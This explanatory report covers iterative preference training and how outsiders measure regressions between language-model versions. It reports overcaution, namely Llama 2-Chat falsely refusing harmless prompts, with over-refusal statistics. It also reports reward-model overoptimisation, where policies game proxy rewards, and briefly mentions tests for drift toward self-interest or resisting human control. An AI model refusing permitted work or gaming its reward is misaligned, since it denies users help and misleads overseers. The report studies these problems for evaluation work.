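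With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2-Chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. In a partial refusal, the model might object to killing time at an airport before suggesting ways to do it. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%.

Removing the system prompt reduced Llama 2-Chat's full refusals to 14% and its partial refusals to 15.6%. This helps to settle the disagreement over whether the system prompt or the training caused such refusals. Both tests used the same weights, so the system prompt caused much of the problem, but the remaining refusals must have come from training. They could be erratic; without the system prompt, the model would explain how to build a weapon in Minecraft but would not help a user beat a partner at checkers.

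Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after an earlier draft of this study and other criticism. Removing the system prompt made the model only slightly less safe on this test. The model didn't fully comply with any of the 200 unsafe prompts in either set-up, but it partly complied with five without the system prompt and one with it.

Röttger and colleagues suggested that the model had become too sensitive to particular words. If "kill" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, the model could learn to refuse any request containing the word. They could not check this because Meta had not published the training data. But Meta's own experiment supports their explanation, since false refusals on prompts with alarming words became more common as safety data increased.

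Meta's 27% on borderline prompts is close to the XSTest result of 29.6% without the system prompt, which counts both full and partial refusals. Meta's much lower figure of 0.05% comes from ordinary requests. The comparison with XSTest is rough because Meta used different prompts, an automatic classifier and experimental variants. XSTest also does not show how often ordinary users would meet a false refusal, because its prompts are short English questions chosen to be difficult. Some, such as a request for James Bond's social security number, are unlikely in everyday use.

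### What Llama 3 kept and changed

Meta kept the repeated rounds for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new preference data and new SFT examples. Labellers still compared answers from two different models and graded their preference on a four-point scale. They could now also edit the winning answer to improve it, so some prompts had three ranked answers: the edited version, the original winner and the loser.

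Meta dropped the margin from the reward model's loss because it helped less as the data grew. Meta also discarded comparisons with the two weakest preference grades, which removed the near-ties that had accumulated during work on Llama 2-Chat.

DPO replaced PPO because it needed less computing power and did better on instruction-following tests. Meta trained the reward model on all the suitable comparisons collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, because their answers were closest to what the current policy would write. Meta also added a term to the DPO loss that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer probable. This counters basic DPO's tendency to make both answers less likely.

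For rejection sampling, Meta usually took 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the best checkpoint of the previous round. Llama 2-Chat got worse at rhyme under a similar arrangement, but here Meta could use whichever checkpoint was best at the relevant skill for some prompts. Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings, so the result depended less on any single run.

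The team addressed style more directly. After seeing too many emojis and exclamation marks in the early rounds, it wrote rules to remove or edit examples that contained them. It also limited the proportion of answers with phrases like "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". In later rounds, it used system prompts during rejection sampling to steer answers towards the desired tone and format, and the model learned that style from the selected answers.

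Meta now measured false refusals alongside safety violations throughout development. Its internal tests contained more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, including borderline ones such as how to steal the spotlight from a best friend. Meta added similar prompts to the training data for SFT and DPO to teach the model to answer requests that merely resemble dangerous ones. The team also wrote guidelines for the tone of refusals and revised older safety examples to match.

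The right mixture depended on model size. The 8-billion-parameter version needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar safety, and smaller models were worse at distinguishing borderline prompts from dangerous ones. The trade-off between safety and false refusals remained even in the largest model, which had 405 billion parameters. Without a separate safety filter, that model broke Meta's safety rules much less often than a competing open model but had a higher rate of false refusals. Outsiders cannot reproduce the comparison because Meta kept the test prompts private and did not name the competitor.

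## A simulation of four rounds: what to keep from earlier versions

Anthropic and Meta both had to decide whether to carry over old preference labels, old reward models or the last policy's weights to each new version. Their papers cannot show the effect of each choice separately, because both companies were also changing their data and training methods. Wolf and colleagues varied these choices separately in a simulation of four rounds. They wanted to know whether repeated rounds eliminate overoptimisation, which researchers at OpenAI had already measured for a single round.

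### Overoptimisation in one round

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing how good the answers are throughout training, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labellers with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained much smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

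For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple formula:

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, and R is the gain in gold score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α sets how much the policy gains from moving away from its starting model, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β.

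With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold score peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10, where the KL divergence is about 106. The score falls to 2.0 at d = 20, and at d = 28 the policy is no better than it was at the start.

Rejection sampling stays much closer to the starting model than reinforcement learning does. Choosing the best of 10 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.4, and the best of 30 to 2.4. Rejection sampling can still overoptimise, but it does so at much smaller divergences, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. A KL penalty did not help in these experiments. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run earlier, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

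DPO follows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth and found that the formula above also fitted DPO and related methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what repeated rounds should achieve. They assumed that a policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a fresh reward model for each step, and that α and β stay the same. Each step then gains (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)), and adding up the k steps gives

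R(d) = d · (α − β log d + β log k)

In the example, one round to d = 20 gains 2.0, but four rounds of 5 gain 10.3, because no single round takes the policy far enough to exploit its reward model heavily. Each extra round helps less, since log k grows slowly. The OpenAI team predicted this but left it to others to test.

### Three choices in every round

In each round of the simulation, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model played the labeller and chose between them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new proxy reward model from the same initial checkpoint and used PPO to train a policy against it for 6,000 steps. From the second round onwards they had older material to reuse, which gave them three choices:

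| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data for the new reward model | The newest batch; all batches pooled; an equal sample from every batch, with the total size held constant |
| Reward for training the policy | The newest reward model's score; the average score of all reward models so far; the lowest of their scores; the score of one model made by averaging their weights |
| Starting checkpoint for the policy | The SFT model; the previous round's policy; a blend of the weights with which the previous round began and ended |

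The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Even with models this small, one run of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The team ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy reward model and the simulated labeller, whose score counts as the gold score.

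The KL penalty was very weak, with a strength of 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 lowered the reward by only 0.02 points. Policies could therefore move far enough to overoptimise. This suits an experiment on overoptimisation, but it makes the failures more severe than they would be in a run that a developer stopped early.

### Pooling old labels

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence, whichever preference data the team used.

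Repeated rounds help because the labeller sees the previous policy's tricks, such as padding, and marks them down, so the next reward model learns to penalise them.

Pooling all the batches gave the best results, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, and it was already ahead in the second round. However, by the fourth round pooling also gave the reward model 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options still had 1,000. The equal sample, which also included old labels, did only slightly better than the newest batch alone. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore seems to come from the number of labels, and little from their age.

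Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The two studies used different models, but 1,000 comparisons is a small set, so every added batch could make a large difference. Meta had more than a million comparisons by the end of its work on Llama 2-Chat, so it probably had less to gain from adding more. Pooling may still help a large developer by preserving labels on subjects that the newest batch misses, but the simulation did not test this.

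The improvements flattened after about three rounds. As the proxy's agreement with the labeller increased, there were fewer errors left to correct. Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration. When the team compared the whole distribution of proxy and gold scores instead of their averages, the gap between the two scores widened again at high divergence in all four rounds, and it widened fastest in the first.

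### Merging reward models

Keeping old reward models is an alternative to keeping their training data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging either the reward models' scores or their weights worked about as well as using the newest reward model alone. This is probably because the older models had not been trained on answers like the latest policy's, so their scores for those answers added little information.

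Merging worked better with 160-million-parameter models. By the fourth round, using the reward models' average or lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data. The lowest score is a cautious choice because a policy can earn a high reward only with an answer that every reward model rates highly. However, all the old reward models have to run throughout training, whereas averaging their weights leaves only one model to run.

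Evidence also supports keeping a separate reward model. Basic DPO doesn't need one, but many developers run DPO in rounds, using a reward model to choose the best and worst of the policy's new answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared the two approaches using the same initial labels. The version with repeated rounds performed consistently better, even though it received no new labels from the simulated labeller. The separate reward model also predicted preferences between newly generated answers more accurately than the DPO policy's own probabilities did. The researchers concluded that the benefit of repeated rounds comes partly from the fresh answers and partly from the separate reward model.

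### Restarting the policy

Restarting from the SFT model in every round was the most robust choice, and continuing from the previous policy did much worse. Policies that had overoptimised in the first round did so again in the second, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled data the same way but restarted from the SFT model improved every time.

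The failure occurs because PPO can only raise the probability of answers that the policy generates, and long training makes those answers less varied. If a policy has stopped generating plain, direct answers, even an excellent new reward model can't reinforce them. Llama 2-Chat may have lost its ability to rhyme because of a similar shortage of good samples. A KL penalty measured from the start of the current round can make recovery even harder, because it penalizes moving away from a checkpoint that is already damaged. In this simulation the penalty was probably too weak to matter.

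Policies with blended weights improved from round to round, and more so with the larger reward model, but they still performed worse than those that restarted from the SFT model. Blending also failed to recover the runs that had overoptimised most severely. Wolf and colleagues suspected that with more rounds it might match or even outperform restarting, since it keeps some of the earlier training.

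The 2022 formula for k rounds assumes that each round continues from the last policy, which was the least successful option here. It predicts a large gain only if each round ends before the policy has gone too far. In the earlier example, a single round of d = 30 loses 0.6 points, so four such rounds in a row would lose 2.4. A developer who continues from the last policy needs a reliable way to tell when to stop, while one who restarts can recover from a bad round.

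Anthropic's weekly loop in 2022 had already combined pooled comparisons with restarts, the pairing that later did best in the simulation.

### From the simulation to a product

The simulated policy was about a thousandth of the size of the largest Llama 3 model. That gap may matter less for overoptimisation than it seems, because Gao and colleagues found that the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though. The size of the reward model clearly does matter, since merging looked far better at 160 million parameters than at 70 million. The finding that merging adds little may therefore not hold for a reward model hundreds of times larger.

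Four rounds is also a short history. A later Meta project ran to fifteen versions, of which the twelfth failed.

A bigger difference is that the simulated labeller's preferences never changed. Every old label was still valid in the fourth round, so pooling could only add correct information. Companies revise their guidelines, and old labels can then train the reward model to reward behaviour the developer no longer wants.

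Suppose a developer used to want its chatbot to refuse questions about lock-picking but now wants it to answer them. In three old batches of preference data, labellers preferred the answer to the refusal in 20% of pairs. Under the new guidelines, they prefer it in 90%. After one new batch of the same size is added, the answer is preferred in only 37.5% of all pairs, so the retrained reward model still scores the refusal higher. A second new batch raises the figure to 48%. A third raises it to 55%, but by then the developer may have released two more versions that refuse.

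Sampling equally from every batch would not help, because it leaves these proportions unchanged. Merging reward models would also carry over the old preference. Using only the newest batch, one of the weaker options in the simulation, would correct the refusals at once but throw away valid labels on everything else. As a compromise, the developer could relabel or remove only the pairs that the new rule affects, but this requires a record of the guidelines behind each label.

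The simulation's results are also averages over all 2,000 test instructions. Wolf and colleagues did not track individual behaviours, so their work shows which choices protect overall quality but not which would have preserved a skill like rhyming.

The gold score is also limited as a measure of sycophancy, because it treats the labeller's preferences as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. If labellers like flattery, a reward model that matches their preferences perfectly will reward it, and more rounds will only bring the model closer to those preferences.

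### Whether distance predicts forgetting

RLHF can also damage abilities that the new training doesn't target, which researchers call the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin and colleagues found a pronounced tax on standard language tasks in a 3-billion-parameter model. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off among the remedies they compared. This restores some of the lost ability but tends to give up some of the improvement from RLHF, so the developer has to choose how much of each version to use.

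Predicting forgetting during training would be more convenient than testing every old behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed predicting it from the KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the old scores almost unchanged. SFT reached similar results on the new task but lost much more of the old ability.

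The team looked for the cause in a toy problem. A small network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. Many solutions were therefore perfect, but some were closer to the original network than others. KL divergence from the original network accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the network learned by SFT or by reinforcement learning. The researchers then calculated the closest perfect solution and used it as the SFT examples. The resulting network forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that the distance matters more than the algorithm. In the language models, the same kind of fit accounted for 71% of the variation.

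Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. Some of their tests resemble ordinary chat. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model began with a win rate of 41.6%. This fell to 23.5% after SFT on prompts with precise formatting instructions, but was 43.1% after reinforcement learning on the same task instead.

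But they disputed the role of KL. Its correlation with forgetting across their models and tasks was only 0.52, so KL would explain about 27% of the variation if the relationship were linear. They used two forms of SFT, one with answers from a larger model and one with the model's own initial answers. In four of the six published comparisons between the two, the model that moved further from its starting point forgot less.

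The two results conflict less than their numbers make it seem. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, whereas Chen and colleagues calculated a single correlation over tasks whose divergences ranged from 0.4 to more than 1,200. In all six comparisons by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. KL divergence is quite good at distinguishing reinforcement learning from methods that cause more forgetting, but it is unreliable for choosing between two versions of SFT.

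Both teams traced the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a method related to DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, behaved more like SFT. Chen and colleagues showed that SFT forgot far less if the current model wrote a new set of training answers before each pass through the prompts. Answers written once by the initial model did not have this effect. This supports drawing fresh samples for each round of rejection sampling.

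However, neither study involved human preferences. A program could check whether each answer was right, so there was no flawed reward model to exploit. A small KL divergence is less reassuring when the reward is a learned score because, as Gao and colleagues pointed out, a tiny but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially. For example, a new habit of opening with a compliment may change only the first few words of each answer.

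Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested the idea by trying to predict negative flips on individual questions between released models, including from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. No measure worked best on every task. The new model's confidence in its answer best predicted the flips on multiple-choice questions and easier maths, while KL and similar comparisons between versions more often added useful information on harder maths and code. All of the questions had answers that a program could mark, so the study cannot show whether any of these signals would detect a change in tone.

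### Learning one preference after another

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to the problem of revising a chatbot's behaviour, because it examined models that went through DPO twice, each time with a different goal. One experiment used Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, in both orders. The second stage taught the new goal and weakened the earlier one without erasing it. The model still favoured the preferred answers for the earlier goal in 61.4% of pairs in one order and 55.4% in the other, both above the neutral baseline.

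The pattern differed when the two goals were coherence and verbosity. Across the experiments, a second stage sometimes weakened the earlier preference, sometimes left it alone and sometimes strengthened it. A developer therefore cannot assume that each revision weakens the previous one by a fixed amount. The average could also stay stable while individual pairs changed, because some moved towards the preferred answer and others moved away from it.

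## GPT-4 between March and June 2023: how outsiders measure regressions

By summer 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied degrading it. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, Willison thought it more likely that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He also complained that the models changed every few months without documentation. Outsiders could not see what OpenAI had changed in training, and they had no A/B tests. But OpenAI offered programmers dated snapshots from March and June, so anyone could send both versions the same prompts.

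Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, did this for GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They used the default system prompt and a low temperature of 0.1. The revised version of their paper covers eight tasks and a separate test of simple instructions. GPT-4's results included these:

| Test | Prompts | What counted | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Answered directly | 21% | 5% |
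| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions, with an instruction not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" | 100 | Obeyed | 74% | 19% |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | Code ran as submitted and passed | 52% | 10% |
| Prime or composite number | 1,000 | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | 500 | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The researchers chose sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June, which they interpreted as a gain in safety. Its average response also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. In one example, the March version explained its refusal in a paragraph, while the June version apologised in one sentence. GPT-3.5 answered more of the questions in June, up from 2% to 8%. These results don't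 show whether false refusals rose, because measuring them requires harmless prompts like those in XSTest.

The opinion survey used questions from public polls, such as whether the United States will become less important in the world. GPT-4 usually picked an option in March, but in June it often replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered almost every question, but 27% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues ran each version twice to see how much of this was chance. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

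Some large drops came from small changes in format. In the programming test, the prompt asked for code only, but the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks meant for a chat window, which an automatic grader rejects. In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version capitalised the bracketed word. A person might not notice the change, but a program that expects the exact text would fail almost every time.

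### Changed behaviour or lost ability

The first version of the paper spread quickly as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the paper showed a change in the model's behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, which developers do not repeat for each update. Fine-tuning affects which abilities appear in response to a given prompt. A new version can therefore fail on an old prompt and still be able to do the task.

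The first version of the paper tested GPT-4's programming only by checking whether its code ran as submitted. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, the June version of GPT-4 solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version. GPT-4 had become better at writing code but worse at following the formatting instruction.

The prime-number test had a different fault. At first it contained 500 numbers, all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task.

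Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and the March version still scored 84%. The two teams had chosen different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could spot many of these easy cases, which is a real but modest skill. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so it scored about 51% on the mixed test, but it would have scored about 2% on the primes alone and nearly 100% on the composites alone.

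The revised paper's other maths test, which avoids the yes-or-no problem, asked GPT-4 to reason step by step and count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Between March and June, the average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10, and accuracy fell by more than half. Without the request for reasoning, the March version scored 27% and the June version 32%. This suggests that the June version did worse because it stopped writing out the steps, not because it had become worse at arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor had also reproduced the loss of steps in the prime-number test.

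The objection undermines the claim that GPT-4 had lost mathematical or programming ability, but not the results on refusals, opinions and formatting or the finding that it failed to reason when asked, because those concerned behaviour. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

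The distinction between behaviour and ability may not help a user whose prompt has stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a change in behaviour can break a product as badly as a loss of ability can. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists instability after updates as a separate risk for products such as clinical research software. Such a product may pass validation and then behave differently after an update, even though nobody has edited its code.

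### Counting negative flips

On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

Suppose an old version answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly and the new one answers 84. The new version may have kept all 80 and gained four, or it may have lost six and gained ten. In the second case, the six lost prompts are negative flips. They make up 6% of all the prompts, or 7.5% of the 80 that the old version got right.

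Both percentages are called the negative flip rate. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) brought the measure from image recognition to language models. That paper divides by all items, as does *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024). Sheng and Lu divide by the items the old version got right. A related measure, backward trust compatibility, is the share of those items that the new version still gets right, which is 92.5% in the example.

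The choice of denominator matters most when the old version was weak. Echterhoff and colleagues tested four maths updates. The update from a model based on Microsoft's Phi 1 to one based on Phi 1.5 had the lowest rate of negative flips, at 2.0% of all items. But the old model had solved only 3.4% of the items, so the new one failed on about 59% of those.

Flips also occur when the developer hasn't tried to change anything. Xie and colleagues retrained the same small language model with a different random seed. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, average accuracy stayed at 86.03%, but 4.17% of the items flipped from right to wrong, so an equal share must have flipped the other way. A developer who sees a 4% flip rate after adding new preference data therefore can't assume the data caused it. Retraining on the old data with a new seed would show how many flips to expect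 without the new data.

### Prompts that stop working

In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor named prompt sensitivity as one of the hard problems in evaluation, because a result may reflect the wording of the prompt more than the model. An update can also change which wording works best. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) tested this in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* using toxicity detection, where the model labels a comment as toxic or non-toxic. They compared five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, treating each pair as a possible update. With four prompts and two datasets, this gave 80 comparisons.

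Accuracy fell in 58.8% of them, and about 70% of those falls exceeded five percentage points. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, accuracy on one dataset fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the same instruction included two examples. Programmers who used the model's undated name received this update automatically. If they had tested only one prompt, they could have called the update an improvement or a regression, depending on which prompt they chose.

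Overall, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong, apparently counted over all items. Ma and colleagues sampled answers 20 times and found that 63.8% of the regressions involved a model that gave the same answer every time, so most regressions weren't close calls.

The regressions were also concentrated in toxic comments, which made up 42.5% of a dataset of discussions from the programming site GitHub but accounted for 90% of the regressions. This may explain an odd result from an earlier update, which lowered accuracy on the GitHub dataset by 16.8 points on average but raised it on a set of general web comments by 11.8 points. Only 41 of the 1,000 web comments were toxic, so a model that called everything non-toxic would score 95.9%, better than any model and prompt in the study. A shift towards answering "non-toxic" would therefore raise accuracy on the web comments and lower it on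 GitHub. The prime-number test had the same weakness, since a model could score highly by favouring one answer.

Ma and colleagues recommend setting pass marks for slices, which are groups of similar test items, such as toxic comments about politics. Single predictions flip too often to serve as pass-or-fail tests, and an average over the whole set is too coarse. They also recommend recording each prompt's wording alongside the model version.

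### Reducing flips and routing around them

A developer can train a new model to keep the old one's correct answers. Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple and the University of California San Diego studied companies that take a base model and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task. When the base model changes, the company has to train a new adapter. The researchers' method, MUSCLE, then trains this adapter further on the same task. The model being trained learns to match the new model's probabilities where it predicts the next token correctly, and the old model's where it predicts wrongly.

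The method worked best when the two versions were about equally good. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, negative flips on a multiple-choice test of everyday situations fell from 10.3% to 6.1% of items, a reduction of about 40%. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, which alone would have removed some flips, but total errors fell by only about 24%, so flips fell by more than the gain in accuracy would suggest.

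There was little benefit when the versions differed widely. Learning from the old model is less useful when it is usually wrong. On the same test, flips fell by only 5% for the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, and they rose by 8% from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. On maths problems, flips fell by 2% for the Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 update, but accuracy also fell by three points.

MUSCLE also needs training examples with a known target, which makes it harder to apply to tone. A developer could use answers from the old version that people liked, but would have to exclude any that showed the habits the update was supposed to remove. Echterhoff and colleagues warned that their method could pass on the old model's biases.

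Negative flips are hard to measure in free-form writing, even when reference texts exist. The same study scored summaries by counting the words they shared with reference summaries, and treated any drop in score as a negative flip. By that measure, almost 49% of items regressed between Llama 1 and Llama 2, although the average score rose slightly. Many of those drops may be too small for a reader to notice, so a test of style needs a minimum drop that counts as a regression.

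Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the requests on which the new one seems likely to regress. Sheng and Lu, who found no signal that predicted flips best on every task, tested this by sending 10% of requests to the old model. In one maths update, low confidence in the new model's answer caught 40% of the flips, while comparing the two versions caught 26.7%. In one programming update, the comparison caught 29.4% and confidence caught none. They also tested a second programming update, but the only clear net gain came from using the comparison in the first. It was 1.8 points on a test of 164 problems, or about three problems. The old model also fails on some requests that the new one gets right, which can cancel the gain.

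The signals were weaker in realistic conditions. On a difficult multiple-choice test, the researchers measured how often the new model's confidence ranked a flip as riskier than an item that did not flip. The rate was 82% to 85% among items the old model had answered correctly, but only 59% to 63% over all items, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The second result is the relevant one because, in use, nobody knows in advance which requests the old model would get right. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer would need to test the choice again on new requests.

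### Separating change from chance

Most flip counts compare one answer from each version. If a model declines a request in half of its samples, this comparison will show a change half the time even if the model is identical. Testers can instead sample each prompt repeatedly and check whether the rate of refusal differs between versions.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method for this from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's improvement exceeds measurement error. He asked each model 2,000 exam questions ten times each and computed

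index = (p_new − p_old) / S

where p_old and p_new are the shares of correct answers to a question and S is an estimate of how far the difference would vary by chance. If the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the question counts as reliably changed. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Over the whole test, 11.0% of the questions improved reliably and 10.3% got reliably worse.

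Cacioli also compared this method with the usual one, which takes a single answer from each version at temperature 0. The usual method flagged 329 changes, but repeated sampling did not confirm 83 of them. The usual method also missed 179 of the 425 changes that repeated sampling found.

The method probably labels too many changes as reliable. For the Llama pair, S was 0.085, so a difference of two answers out of ten counted as reliable. But if both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores out of ten will differ by two or more about half the time. S is too small for such questions because it averages over many others that a model always got right or always got wrong. Cacioli acknowledged that a statistical model in which the noise varies by question would handle this better.

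He checked the totals by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, results got worse on 254 questions, but shuffling could plausibly produce as many as 299. For Llama, the published counts conflict. The 10.3% rate implies that results got worse on 206 questions in the full test, but the paper reports 270 in a subset of it, and the limit from shuffling was 229. The results therefore support repeated sampling more strongly than they support any particular number of reliable regressions.

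### Building a test without an answer key

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first checks for noise in a simpler way, by testing the same model twice. Any difference between the two runs comes from chance or from the scoring. Kaplan wanted to detect whether further training makes a model more self-interested or less willing to accept human control, but much of the design would also work for detecting changes in tone and refusals.

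The chatbot in the earlier example began to praise users who only wanted their spelling corrected. No answer key can list the right wording for every corrected email, but a tester can ask a clear yes-or-no question about each answer, such as "Does it praise either the user or the email?", and compare how often each version does this. The tester should decide which direction counts as worse before seeing the results.

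The prompts and everything sent with them, including the system prompt, the temperature and any tools, should stay the same across versions. If the tester rewords a prompt, the new wording could cause a difference in behaviour. The test set should also include prompts for which the opposite behaviour is correct, like the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Keeping some prompts private helps prevent developers from training on them.

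Both versions should be tested with the settings people use. Kaplan took a model that reasons before answering and trained it on medical advice, increasing the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers showed no clear change until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the share rose, which a test run only with reasoning on could have missed.

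Outside testers also lose access to old versions. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, so testers have to collect enough answers from the old version, including repeated samples, while it is available.

People can score the answers, as Chen and colleagues did for their sensitive questions, but large tests usually need a language model as judge. The tester should use the same version of the judge, with the same instructions, for both sets of answers. If the judge changes between tests, a difference in its standards will look like a difference in the chatbot. When the old judge is no longer available, the new one has to rescore the saved answers. Hiding which version of the chatbot wrote each answer prevents the label from influencing the score.

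A pinned judge can still make mistakes. If it misses one compliment in five in both versions, a rise from 10% to 20% will appear as a rise from 8% to 16%, which understates the increase. The judge's error rate will differ between versions if the new one flatters in a way that the judge fails to detect. Having people label a sample of answers from each version would reveal this.

Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question to make the results depend less on one wording. His two main sets each had 30 questions and 180 paraphrases, but he treated the 30 questions as the independent units, because a model tends to respond similarly to paraphrases of the same question. A common formula for the equivalent number of independent prompts is

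N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where N is the total number of prompts, m is the number of paraphrases per question, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With an invented ρ of 0.5, 180 paraphrases are worth only about 51 independent prompts. Treating them as 180 would make a chance difference look much more certain than it is.

The uncertainty in an average difference between versions comes partly from the choice of prompts and partly from the random draw of each answer. Repeating the same prompts reduces only the second part. If both parts are equal, taking ten samples per prompt lowers the variance by 45% but requires ten times as many answers, while doubling the number of prompts halves the variance with only twice as many. Adding new prompts is therefore a more efficient way to measure an overall rate, but repeats are needed to find out on which individual prompts the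 behaviour has changed.

Finally, the tester should report each behaviour and slice separately. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an overall score for seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted. For refusals, useful slices might be medical questions, violent fiction, and ordinary requests that contain words like "kill".

### How many prompts a test needs

If the old version falsely refuses 2% of harmless requests and the new one refuses 4%, 100 harmless prompts would produce, on average, two refusals from the old version and four from the new, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

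If each version receives different prompts, this takes about 1,140 prompts per version. Sending both versions the same prompts can reduce the number considerably, because any prompt that both answer or both refuse says nothing about which version refuses more. Only the prompts that change matter. The approximate number needed is

n = [1.96 · √D + 0.84 · √(D − Δ²)]² / Δ²

where Δ is the net rise in refusals, here 0.02, and D is the share of prompts that change in either direction.

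| Newly refused | Newly answered | D | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0.02 | About 390 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.04 | About 780 |
| 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.058 | About 1,140 |

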